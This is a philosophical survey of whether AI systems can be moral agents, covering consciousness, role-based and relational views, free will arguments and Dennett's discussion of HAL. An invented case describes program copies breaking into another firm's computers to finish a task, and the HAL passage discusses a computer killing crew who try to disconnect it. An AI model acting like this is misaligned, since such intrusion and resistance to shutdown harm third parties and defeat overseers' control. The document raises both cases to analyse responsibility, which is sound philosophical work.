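### Semler's replies to Véliz

Véliz objects that a moral agent has to feel the pull of a reason. Semler thinks Véliz mistakes what usually happens in people for a requirement. People can make a moral decision coolly, and fear or self-interest sometimes leads them to the wrong one. If a woman's moral decisions seemed to respond to reasons, and we then learned that no feeling had influenced any of them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

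Semler also rejects Véliz's claim that only a being that has felt pain can understand what it means to hurt someone. She doubts that a little experience of pain could explain how much people understand about hurting others. Having been sad, for example, is not enough to understand depression. People also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they cannot imagine what that is like for the octopus. Following the philosopher Dror, Semler argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how it felt.

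Semler's cases show that moral understanding extends well beyond a person's own experience, but they do not show that it could exist without any experience. A person who sees that an octopus's suffering is bad has suffered too, and may be relying on that experience even if it tells her little about octopuses. Semler admits that her claim is to some extent speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why a little experience of pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

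Even a being that understood morality might not be moved to act on it. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If people sometimes help others just because it is right, moral motivation does not always depend on how the agent expects to feel. But Véliz does not need to claim that people act only for pleasure. A woman who pulls a stranger's child out of the road may act out of fear for the child, not to stop feeling afraid.

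Semler's better reply is that an unconscious agent could have unfelt desires for other people's welfare, and might even have more of these than selfish desires, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying the selfish ones. This relies on her earlier claim that a desire is whatever does a desire's job. Most of her disagreement with Véliz is about whether wanting also requires a felt urge. Readers who think it does will reject Semler's claim, but those who accept the claim have little reason to deny that a machine could want the father to be spared distress.

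### What a zombie can prove

Semler also imagines a zombie, in her version a functional duplicate of a human being, that has harmed somebody. It knows it did wrong, can explain why, and may offer to compensate the victim, but it does not know what being harmed feels like. Semler asks why this one gap should stop people from holding it responsible. Véliz considers nearly the same creature and concludes that it is not a moral agent.

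The argument is circular if the zombie is meant to prove that moral knowledge does not require consciousness. Semler stipulates that the zombie knows it did wrong, whereas Véliz could grant only that it behaves as a person with that knowledge would. They agree on everything the zombie does, so its behavior cannot settle which of them is right. The example works better against the narrower claim that a being without feelings would use moral concepts incorrectly, because a functional duplicate of a person would use them as accurately as the person does.

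Some philosophers would object that zombies of Semler's kind are impossible. On their view, the way a system functions determines whether it is conscious, so a functional duplicate of a person would be conscious too. Even then, a machine might be a moral agent, but a machine that duplicated a person would not show that consciousness is unnecessary for moral agency.

Even without the zombie, Semler can still challenge her opponents to name a capacity that moral agency requires and explain why it cannot exist without consciousness. She says her conclusion can be read this way. Those who base responsibility on emotions already have an answer, and she accepts that her argument will not convince them. Véliz's demand for evidence that algorithms feel is a separate matter, because showing that a machine feels nothing would not settle whether a moral agent has to feel.

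### Why Semler excludes present systems

Semler argues only that machines could be moral agents without consciousness. She says that cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents, and that any machine is a long way from becoming one. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she considers large language models and systems that learn by trial and reward, and argues that existing systems lack mental states on either of two leading accounts. Roughly, one account attributes beliefs and desires to whatever shows the right patterns of behaviour, while the other requires the right kind of internal representations. A system without mental states cannot act intentionally, so it lacks the most basic of the four capacities. Semler also thinks that present systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires.

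She concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if their outputs are accurate and reliable, because delegating replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. In the hospital's case, she would object to leaving the decision about the father to the assistant even if it always replied as a good nurse would.

A future machine that did qualify would be an unusual moral agent, because it could deserve praise but praise could not make it happy. Semler thinks that its lack of consciousness would also exclude it from some roles in the moral community. But anyone who wanted to keep such machines from sentencing criminals, for example, would need a reason other than a lack of moral agency.

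### Gudmunsen's epistemic challenge

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues against the consciousness condition by considering how people recognise moral agents. The argument has a simple form.

1. People are competent at judging who is a moral agent.
2. They do not know whether others are conscious.
3. So consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

When the daughter blames a nurse for a careless remark, she does not first find out whether the nurse has experiences. One could object that she doesn't need to, because people probably know that other humans are conscious. One could also object that a concept may have a condition its users cannot check. People identified gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew of atomic numbers, yet nothing is gold unless its atomic number is 79.

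Gudmunsen answers both objections by restricting the second premise to non-humans. People do not know whether non-humans are conscious, even if they know this about one another. Gudmunsen also draws on arguments that the consciousness of non-humans is indeterminate. If there is no definite fact about whether an animal is conscious, people cannot discover the answer the way they discovered the atomic number of gold.

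However, the restriction weakens the first premise. People have learned to recognise moral agents almost entirely by dealing with other humans. When they judge non-humans, they are mostly deciding that animals are not moral agents. A defender of the consciousness condition can say that people have not been shown to recognise moral agency reliably in machines.

Gudmunsen does not conclude that any existing machine is a moral agent. Moral agents must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and Gudmunsen thinks artificial systems normally fail to combine the last two. But if the challenge succeeds, the hospital could decide whether to treat its assistant as a moral agent without first settling whether it was conscious.

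## The case for judging machines by their role instead of their inner life

If Gudmunsen is right, a hospital can set consciousness aside when deciding how to treat its assistant. Some philosophers would set aside the other inner capacities too, either because nobody can settle the dispute about them or because nobody needs to. They ask what role machines should play in moral practices such as assigning responsibility, blaming and apologising.

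### Behdadi and Munthe: a different question

Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate on artificial moral agency and concluded that many participants were arguing about different things, because some define moral agency more loosely than others. Two people with different definitions can agree on every fact about the hospital's assistant and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, and the hospital can't work out what to do from either answer.

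Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people ought to include machines in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. The answer would depend on how valuable the machine's task is, what harm the machine could do, and how sharing responsibility with it would affect people. They compare this with how adults change their view of a child's responsibility as she grows up. Behdadi later developed a practice-focused account of moral agency in animals and machines in a doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*.

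For the hospital, this means deciding which of the father's questions the assistant may answer alone, who reads the exchange in the morning, and who apologises if the reply was bad. A committee could decide most of this without using the words "moral agent". Who should apologise is harder to settle on practical grounds, because the family may think an apology from a program that regrets nothing is worthless.

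One argument for including machines among moral agents begins with the fact that nobody can observe another person's mental states directly. Johansson, whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss, argues that people infer these states from what they can observe, and should treat a machine with the same observable features as if it had the same states. This argument is less persuasive now than when Johansson published it in 2010, because language models have learned from human writing to produce the words by which people recognise remorse or concern in one another. Those words are therefore weaker evidence when a model produces them.

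Behdadi and Munthe also argue, from caution, that it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it is not one than to exclude a real moral agent by mistake. But wrongly including a machine does harm if, as Véliz fears, it lets people escape blame. The harm in wrongly excluding one is less clear. If exclusion would wrong the machine, that is a strong reason for caution, but whether anyone can wrong a machine depends partly on its inner life, which this approach was meant to set aside.

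Behdadi and Munthe also acknowledge what they call a demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out may exclude some people who belong in the practice, and one loose enough to include all those people may let in machines that do not belong. For example, a test that requires explaining one's reasons in words would admit a language model and exclude a woman who lost her speech after a stroke. They say they do not know how serious the problem is.

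### Relational and graded views

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh also give priority to how people and machines deal with one another. According to *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), both hold that a being's moral status depends on its social relationships and not on intrinsic properties such as the capacity to feel pain. Gunkel thinks people respond to another being first and attribute an inner life to it afterwards. He therefore considers the usual order of inquiry, in which people establish what a being is like inside before deciding how to treat it, to be backwards.

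This is mainly a view about moral patients, but Coeckelbergh has extended it to agency. He writes of "virtual" moral agency and responsibility, which depend on how a machine appears and performs. Behdadi and Munthe count him among those who would hold a machine responsible because doing so serves social goals, whether or not the machine deserves blame. They point out that if usefulness were enough, there might also be reason to hold infants or adults with severe intellectual disabilities responsible, though people now excuse them. It is also unclear what blaming a machine would add. The daughter's anger at the assistant might lead its developers to correct it, but a complaint form could do the same.

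The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks some systems are moral agents in a basic sense, which comes in degrees, but are not fully responsible for what they do. Even a robot vacuum cleaner faces a simple moral choice when a ladybird is in its path. Ordinary models suck it up, but engineers have tried to equip a prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account.

Misselhorn draws on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who rate machines separately for autonomy and for sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, is sensitive to moral considerations but has little or no autonomy. A machine that acts for moral reasons needs both, along with inner states that function as beliefs and desires. The vacuum cleaner would need states that function as a desire to spare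 animals and a belief that there is one ahead.

Her account therefore looks inside the machine, but for functions rather than feelings. It lets a hospital say that one assistant is more of a moral agent than another. It also leaves what Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. If a machine is not responsible for the harm it does, and its makers could not have predicted that harm, there may be nobody to blame.

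### Whether to build artificial moral agents

If machines are judged by their role, someone has to decide which roles to give them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject all the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly can do so, while academics continue to study the subject. Formosa and Ryan reply that some machines do need moral reasoning, even though a toaster does not.

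The most important disagreement is about whether safety is enough for a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that something can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home must be trained to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its findings to a human operator, who makes the decision. Engineers can add safety features to prevent harm, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on people. Calling such machines "moral" may also mislead people into thinking the machines care about them.

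Formosa and Ryan answer that designing a machine for safety does not settle whose safety comes first. A robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone would have to choose between patients. Safety can also conflict with other values. If a patient refuses his medicine, a robot designed only for safety might keep trying to make him take it. A robot that could weigh his autonomy against the harm of going without it might let him refuse.

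These examples show that somebody must make a moral decision, but the designers could make it in advance. Stenseke makes this point about a self-driving car that swerves to hit one pedestrian instead of two. The car seems to be carrying out a decision its programmers already made. Formosa and Ryan's argument is stronger where nobody foresaw the situation and there is no time to ask a person.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with unforeseen situations by restricting where machines operate. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. Robbins later compared this approach to a dishwasher, which is safe around people partly because it works inside a box. Self-driving cars would similarly be confined to zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everywhere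 else people would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car might break down in front of another or an animal might get in.

Restriction looks more promising in the hospital. The assistant could refer every question about test results to the staff, whether the news was good or bad, so that the father would learn nothing from being referred. This would work only if someone was on duty to answer him. It would also cover only the questions the hospital had thought of, and patients can ask a language model about anything. The proposed moratorium has a similar weakness. It targets robots sold as ethical reasoners, so it might not apply to a general-purpose chat program that people happen to ask for moral advice.

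Formosa and Ryan follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who would spread responsibility for machines over a network of people. Dog owners can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them, and developers and owners could be partly responsible for machines in the same way. For self-driving cars, a compulsory tax or insurance policy could cover the risk to others. Formosa and Ryan admit that this may not satisfy people who want a particular individual punished.

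### An invented case: programs that break in

Suppose a company runs many copies of a program on a computing task, and some of them break into another firm's computers to get data that would help them finish it. Investigators might well write that the copies had worked together and wanted the data. The other firm would still complain to the company and bill it.

This way of dividing responsibility would fit Misselhorn's view that a machine can act without being fully responsible. It would not prove her right, because talking about what a program wants may just be the easiest way to explain what it did.

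Suppose also that the other copies took no part. If the copies had been employees, their managers would have wanted to know which had refused and which had not been involved, and would have treated those who refused differently from the intruders. Anyone who sees no reason to make such distinctions among the copies is not treating them as moral agents, even if that person talks naturally about what the copies wanted.

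### When the practice is wrong

The main objection to judging machines by their role is that people can be wrong about who is a moral agent. Stenseke describes errors in both directions. Enslaved people plainly had the capacities needed for moral agency, but societies that practised slavery refused to recognise them as moral agents. People who use AI companions may make the opposite mistake by treating a program that lacks those capacities as a moral agent. If moral agency depended only on a society's practices, the slaveholders would not have been mistaken, and a company could turn its program into a moral agent by making it likeable enough for people to treat it as one.

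Behdadi and Munthe can reply that they ask how people should include others in moral practices, not how people actually do, so they can condemn an existing practice as unjust. But anyone who explains why it was unjust to exclude enslaved people will probably mention what those people could understand, choose and feel. Facts about a being's capacities are therefore among the reasons for including it.

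A similar dispute about human responsibility followed P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Some philosophers think responsibility is grounded in the practice of holding people responsible. Others think the practice is justified only when the people held responsible really are.

Stenseke tries to combine the two approaches. One checks whether a being has certain capacities, such as rationality, autonomy and consciousness. The other starts from a particular setting, such as a friendship or a workplace, and treats anyone who responds to its expectations and rules as a moral agent. A list of capacities can apply to everybody, but it misses the differences between settings. For example, people expect things of a close friend that it would be odd to expect of a stranger. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency* (2023), he argued that moral relationships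 involve both what people know of one another and what they owe one another.

In the 2025 account, capacities and practices shape each other over human history, in each person's development and in everyday dealings. For instance, parents hold a small child to account before she fully understands why, and this helps her understand. On this account, a practice can be corrected when it ignores what people can evidently do. Stenseke thinks dealings between people and machines are not yet stable or regular enough to support such general norms. He adds that relationships with machines might take new forms and need not be held to the standard of human relationships.

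The theory gives less guidance on what to do when capacities and practice conflict. Holding a child to account works because she, unlike a boiler, can learn from it. A language model falls somewhere in between, because developers can use people's reactions to train it. But the daughter's anger will not change how the hospital's assistant answers the next patient unless its developers use the exchange to train a later version.

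## Whether a programmed or trained system can choose freely

Many people would refuse to blame a machine in any role, because they think it only does what people made it do. If this means that its makers chose each of its actions, it is true of a cash machine but not of a chess program. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in which it took a pawn while he was attacking its king. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997; republished by the MIT Press Reader as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that the designers did not find the winning moves. He thinks one of the designers would never have dared to take the pawn. The developers of a language model choose even less, because nobody writes its answers or sets its weights by hand.

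The objection could also mean that a machine's construction and its input fix what it does. This is true of most programs, but it rules out free choice only if a choice fixed by earlier causes cannot be free. Incompatibilists accept that premise, which applies to people as much as to machines. The objection may instead be that somebody designed the machine to behave as it does. Most people do not think that anybody designed them in this way, so this version might rule out free choice for machines but not for people.

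### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) gives the best-known argument for incompatibilism. Philosophers call it the consequence argument because it holds that, if determinism is true, everything people do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the distant past. Van Inwagen defines free will as the ability to act otherwise than one does. His textbook *Metaphysics* (2009) compares making a decision to standing at a fork in the road. A person has free will if she can at least sometimes take more than one of the roads.

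Van Inwagen imagines a judge who can save a condemned man by raising his right hand at a certain moment. The judge thinks it over calmly, and nobody has drugged, hypnotised or threatened him. He leaves his hand down, and the man dies. Let *Past* be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, *Laws* be all the laws of physics, and *Present* be a complete description of the world at the moment when he might have raised his hand. Someone can make a description false if he can do something that would guarantee that it is false.

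1. If determinism is true, Past and Laws together entail Present.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, Present would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made Present false.
4. If he could have made Present false, and Past and Laws together entail it, he could have made the combination of Past and Laws false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made Laws false.
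6. He could not have made Laws false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The fourth step relies on a point of logic. "Every train ran on time" entails "the 8.15 ran on time", so anyone who can delay the 8.15 can make both statements false. The fifth relies on the fact that nobody can change what happened before they were born. Van Inwagen's example is the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He could make it false only by going to Alaska. For the sixth, he imagines a physicist who could build a machine that sends protons faster than light but never does because of the cost. In that case nothing ever travels faster than light, but this is not a law of physics, because the physicist could have made it false.

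Most replies concern the word "could". *Discussion of Peter Van Inwagen's "The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism"* compares the argument to an obviously bad one about Abraham Lincoln. If Lincoln was honest, he couldn't have pocketed a penny that wasn't his. But he could have pocketed it, since he wasn't paralysed and knew it was there. So he wasn't honest. The argument fails because "could" changes meaning between the two premises. In a related reply, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis argued that the judge was able to lift his hand, and that if he had, the laws of nature would have been slightly different. Lewis distinguished this from being able to break a law of nature by lifting a hand, and thought that only the latter ability would be incredible.

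Another reply is that the judge could have raised his hand in the sense that matters, because he would have raised it if he had decided to. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List objects that this weakens the idea of free will too much to support people's view of themselves as responsible. The reply also faces a familiar type of counterexample, such as a woman who is terrified of blood. She would bandage a stranger's wound if she decided to, but her terror may prevent her from deciding to, and then it seems wrong to say that she could have done it.

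The argument does not depend on what the judge is made of. If a deterministic program decided the case instead, and Past described the world before anyone wrote the program, every step would be as strong as before. So if the argument is sound, a deterministic human being is no more able to do otherwise than a deterministic program. Anyone who uses it to deny free choice to machines alone must also claim that human beings are not deterministic. In his paper, van Inwagen does not try to show whether they are.

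Incompatibilists who think people have free will, and therefore that determinism is false, are called libertarians, a name unrelated to the political view. Sceptics think that nobody has free will, and some think this would be true even if determinism were false. Compatibilism is the most popular view among philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020 and report the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. About 59 per cent of those who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, compared with 19 per cent for libertarianism and 11 per cent for no free will. Among departments comparable to those in an earlier survey, support for compatibilism changed little, from 59 per cent in 2009 to 63 per cent in 2020, according to PhilPeople's *Free will*.

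Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that its results are a guide to the truth. Still, anyone who dismisses machine choice merely because computers are deterministic assumes that determinism rules out free choice, which most of the philosophers surveyed do not accept. A compatibilist may still think, for some other reason, that no present machine chooses freely.

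### Why a random draw does not make a choice free

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. This randomness normally doesn't give the model the open alternatives that libertarians think free will requires, because the software calculates its random numbers by a formula from a starting value, and the same starting value gives the same numbers again. Engineers could instead use a device that measures quantum events, which many physicists believe have no determining cause, but the model's choice would then depend on the device.

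Calì, in *Free will and algorithms*, makes this point with Deep Blue. If its programmers had told it to make one random move after every twelve good ones, the thirteenth move would be no freer than the others, because it would follow from a random criterion instead of a calculated one. Calì concludes that neither kind of machine is free in the ambitious libertarian sense, and that engineers cannot reproduce such freedom because nobody knows what it is. But if nobody knows what it is, it is hard to be confident that only human beings have it.

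Libertarians face the same difficulty about people. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, describes a device that lights either a red or a white lamp, with equal probability and no determining cause. When Clara switches it on, it isn't up to her which lamp lights. Suppose her decision to switch it on, which commits her to a bet, was also undetermined and equally likely to go either way. If we rewound the world to just before she decided and let it run again several hundred times, she would accept the bet in about half of the runs and decline it in the rest, although nothing before the decision differed. It is hard to say what makes the decision up to Clara when the colour of the lamp is not.

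This replay comes from van Inwagen, who believes that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. He calls free will a mystery because he cannot see how an undetermined act could be free. Laura Ekstrom replies that an act can be a matter of chance, meaning that its probability was less than one, and still be something the agent planned and intended. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, argues that van Inwagen's argument fails on each of four meanings of "chance". Shabo avoids the word "chance" and asks libertarians what difference between Clara's decision and the lamp makes the decision hers. She acted intentionally, which is a real difference, but a compatibilist can say the same of a determined act.

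McCall and Lowe think that the replay wrongly puts all the indeterminism into the single event of choosing. A libertarian can locate it in deliberation instead, for instance in which considerations come to mind and how long a person spends on each. Some language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and each random draw affects what comes next, so chance is spread through the whole process. This looks more like human deliberation than a coin toss does, but it doesn't show what the model contributes beyond the probabilities. If the hospital's assistant gave a truthful reply a probability of 70 per cent and a lie 30 per cent, its training and instructions would explain those figures, but nothing about the assistant would explain why this father got the lie.

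### Responsibility without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt tried to show that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black can control what Jones does, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems as responsible for it as he would have been if Black had not been there.

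If Frankfurt is right, the consequence argument could be sound and people could still be responsible in a deterministic world. The main objection concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign, such as a blush, guarantees Jones's decision, then his decision was already determined, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones might still decide otherwise before Black can act, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have produced more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

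Dennett makes a similar point with the example of Martin Luther. When the church demanded that Luther withdraw his criticisms, he supposedly said that he could do no other, and nobody takes this as an excuse. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers that Luther could have backed down but would have had to abandon his values. So List keeps alternative possibilities as one of his three conditions for free will, although he thinks an agent can have them even if its physical parts are deterministic.

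John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer's example is a learner driving a car with two sets of controls. She turns right, so the instructor does not intervene, but he would have turned the car right himself if she had tried anything else. She steered the car to the right even though she could not have made it go left. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is the kind of control that responsibility requires. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons and be the agent's own.

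To respond to reasons, the process must recognise them in a pattern that others can understand, and some of them must be moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. A shoplifter who would refrain from stealing if a child's life depended on it meets this second requirement, while someone with an irresistible compulsion does not. Alfred Mele thinks the requirement is too weak. He describes a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man would respond to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding.

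The process becomes the agent's own when he takes responsibility for it. This means that he sees himself as the source of his actions, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame him for them, and holds these views on the basis of appropriate evidence. Children learn to see themselves this way by observing what their actions do and how their parents react. These conditions do not explicitly exclude a machine. A language model's written statement that it takes responsibility would prove little, since developers can train it to write one. Fischer and Ravizza require appropriate evidence partly to exclude people in whom someone has implanted the right view of themselves. A machine would therefore need an accurate way to learn what its actions do, and its view of itself would have to depend on what it learned.

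### Pereboom and Mele: agents made to order

Some incompatibilists agree with Frankfurt that an agent can be responsible without having alternatives, but say it must be the ultimate source of what it does. Calì quotes Kant's version of this worry. Kant wrote that if determinism were the whole truth about people, each would be like an automaton that a craftsman had built and wound up. The nearest causes of its movements would be inside it, but the ultimate cause would lie "in an alien hand".

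Derk Pereboom turned this kind of worry into an argument in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and later revised the argument. A man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum is not acting under compulsion, is content with his own motives, and can recognise and act on moral reasons. Pereboom gives four accounts of how Plum came to kill White.

1. Neuroscientists act on Plum's brain by remote control and make him reason selfishly just before he decides.
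2. Neuroscientists programmed his brain at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this now leads inevitably to the killing.
3. His family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist, with the same result.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe, which also led inevitably to the killing.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe. The fourth case involves no scheming neuroscientists, but Pereboom thinks this does not matter, because Plum would be no more responsible if his brain programming had come from a machine that formed by accident.

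Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves designing a person from conception rather than tampering with his brain. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a particular event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, and she works out that a zygote with a certain arrangement of atoms, placed in a certain woman, will grow into a man who brings the event about, so she makes it. The man, Ernie, grows up rational and self-controlled, and thirty years later he thinks carefully and does what she intended. The argument's premises are that Ernie is not free or responsible, and that his origin does not differ in any relevant way from that of a normal zygote in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele does not endorse this conclusion, because he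 is undecided about compatibilism.

Neither argument can be used to exclude machines alone, even though Ernie at first sight resembles a machine whose designer has planned its behaviour. Both depend on the premise that design makes no important difference, so anyone who thinks that it does is rejecting that premise and has to explain what the difference is. Suppose that a second man, identical to Ernie atom for atom, grew in the same surroundings from a zygote that formed in the usual way. He would think the same thoughts and act for the same reasons. It would be strange if Diana's plan alone meant that he could be blamed and Ernie could not.

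Compatibilists have replied to the two arguments in different ways. What Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply accepts that the cases are alike and holds that the manipulated agent is responsible. McKenna suggests starting with Pereboom's fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary person and isn't obviously blameless, and working back to the first. A soft-line reply says that the manipulated agent lacks something that ordinary people have. In the first case, one could say that the selfish reasoning belongs to the neuroscientists because Plum never made it his own. This is plausible, but the same reply doesn't work for Ernie, who can acquire his view of himself exactly as other children do. Fischer therefore takes a hard line on Ernie and says that he can be as responsible as anyone else.

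### Is training a kind of manipulation?

Manipulation ordinarily happens to somebody who already has values and some ability to assess reasons, and it bypasses that ability. The first stage of a language model's training is closer to the making of Ernie's zygote, because the weights start out more or less random and there is no agent yet whose reasoning could be bypassed. But Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do thirty years later. Developers are more like parents in that they cannot predict most of what a model will do, and training can give it tendencies they neither wanted nor expected.

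Later training is harder to classify. Suppose a model gives honest answers, even in new situations, and its developers then train it to flatter customers. The algorithm changes the weights without giving the model any reason to flatter. This is fairly close to what the neuroscientists do in Pereboom's first two cases if the model had values before the change, but otherwise it is only a repair or bad engineering.

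Parents shape a child's values too, but mostly by talking to her and letting her see the results of what she does, and she can argue with them. Developers can keep every version of a model and restore an earlier one if they dislike how it has turned out, which parents cannot do with a child. If the system remains in their hands, developers can also go on changing it for as long as people use it, whereas Diana leaves Ernie alone once she has made him. The developers' continuing control is probably a better reason for doubting a model's independence than the fact that somebody designed it.

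A compatibilist could accept that training is like manipulation and still think a trained machine could be responsible. Frankfurt took such a view of people. He thought responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with the desires he acts on, not on how he came to have them. Others would reject the comparison, arguing that good training, unlike brainwashing, leaves the system able to examine what it has learned. Whether that is true depends on the system.

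The company that makes a machine may be responsible too, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the machine's share. When a woman hires a killer, her guilt doesn't make him less guilty. List cites a similar argument by Kendy Hess about corporations. People set up corporations for a purpose and write their rules, so corporations may look like puppets, but Hess argues that they act from their own reasons-responsive processes and are morally responsible. Not everyone will accept that a corporation is an agent, but those who do already believe in one kind of responsible agent that people designed.

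### Dennett on HAL

Dennett asks whether HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film and novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, commits murder when it kills four members of the crew. The law requires a guilty state of mind, such as a purpose, a belief or negligence, but it does not require the killer to feel anything. Dennett thinks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, already had simple versions of beliefs and purposes. It could not be guilty of much, because chess gave it no opportunity to do wrong, but it deserved the credit for beating Kasparov. Dennett would also congratulate the IBM team, as one might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents when he wins.

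Dennett thinks moral responsibility requires abilities that Deep Blue lacked. An agent must be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticise its habits of thought. HAL seems able to do this, since it says it cannot get rid of a suspicion about the mission. A responsible agent must also know enough about human life to understand what it is doing to people. Dennett expects that years of learning, probably with a body, are the only practical way for a machine to gain this knowledge. But he thinks somebody could in principle write the finished design by hand, including false memories of a childhood. Because this machine would have the same abilities as one with a real past, he concludes that it would have the same moral standing. This implies that being designed, even in every detail, does not excuse an agent from moral responsibility.

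Brainwashing might excuse HAL, however, and Dennett asks how it differs from the training that makes students more responsible. He answers that students can still think for themselves afterwards. New evidence and good arguments can change their minds, whereas someone who has become largely immune to experiences that ought to influence him has a diminished capacity. Developers may deliberately make a model hard to talk out of its refusal to help with a poisoning. Like Luther's firmness, this does not show brainwashing, provided that the model would still respond to a reason that ought to influence it, such as evidence that the "poison" is a medicine.

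HAL might have other excuses that people also use. A damaged component could have caused something like a mental breakdown, or HAL might have killed in self-defence. Dennett says that if he had to defend HAL in court, he would argue that disconnecting it was an assault but not murder, since Dave left the memory units intact and someone could have put them back. HAL may not have known this, in which case its ignorance might excuse it. Dennett suggests that people might then blame its trainers for not telling it.

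## Tests of free will applied to present AI systems

HAL's abilities come from its story, but people need conditions they can check to find out whether a real machine chooses freely. List proposes three, which he would apply equally to people, animals and machines.

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** the system has different courses of action to choose from.
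- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who hurts somebody does not. List sets out these conditions without claiming that any present system meets them.

### When an explanation needs beliefs and goals

List takes his method, the intentional stance, from Dennett. It involves explaining and predicting what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that people can predict usefully and extensively in this way. List thinks many readers will feel that this makes agency depend on the observer. He therefore treats a good intentional explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

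List gives the example of asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. A physical account of every particle in both cabs would miss what the journeys have in common, which is that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. List argues that if the best explanations of behaviour need beliefs and intentions, and nothing else in science conflicts with them, people may take them to be real, at least provisionally. Economists likewise take unemployment to be real, though it does not appear in physics either.

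*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that the intentional stance is only a strategy for prediction. It establishes at most that a system behaves as if it were an agent, and anyone who claims more needs independent evidence. List can accept part of this, because he also requires the intentional explanation to be better than its rivals. A thermostat's mechanism explains everything it does more simply than a "belief" that the room is cold. He says the same of a chess program, which one can describe as a function from positions to moves. He is stricter than Dennett, who credited Deep Blue with simple beliefs and purposes. But if a system is so complex that nobody can in practice explain it without mentioning goals, List would treat it as he treats people.

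However, what people can explain in practice depends on their tools. If researchers learned to trace each of a language model's answers through its weights, it would be odd to conclude that the model had just lost its free will. List could reply that the trace, like the physical account of the taxis, would leave out what many answers have in common. That would be a good reply if beliefs and goals explained these common features, but only experiments could show whether they do.

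### Two tests of causal control

List says a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances.

1. Without the mental state, the person would have acted differently.
2. With it, the person would have done the same thing even if the situation had been slightly different.

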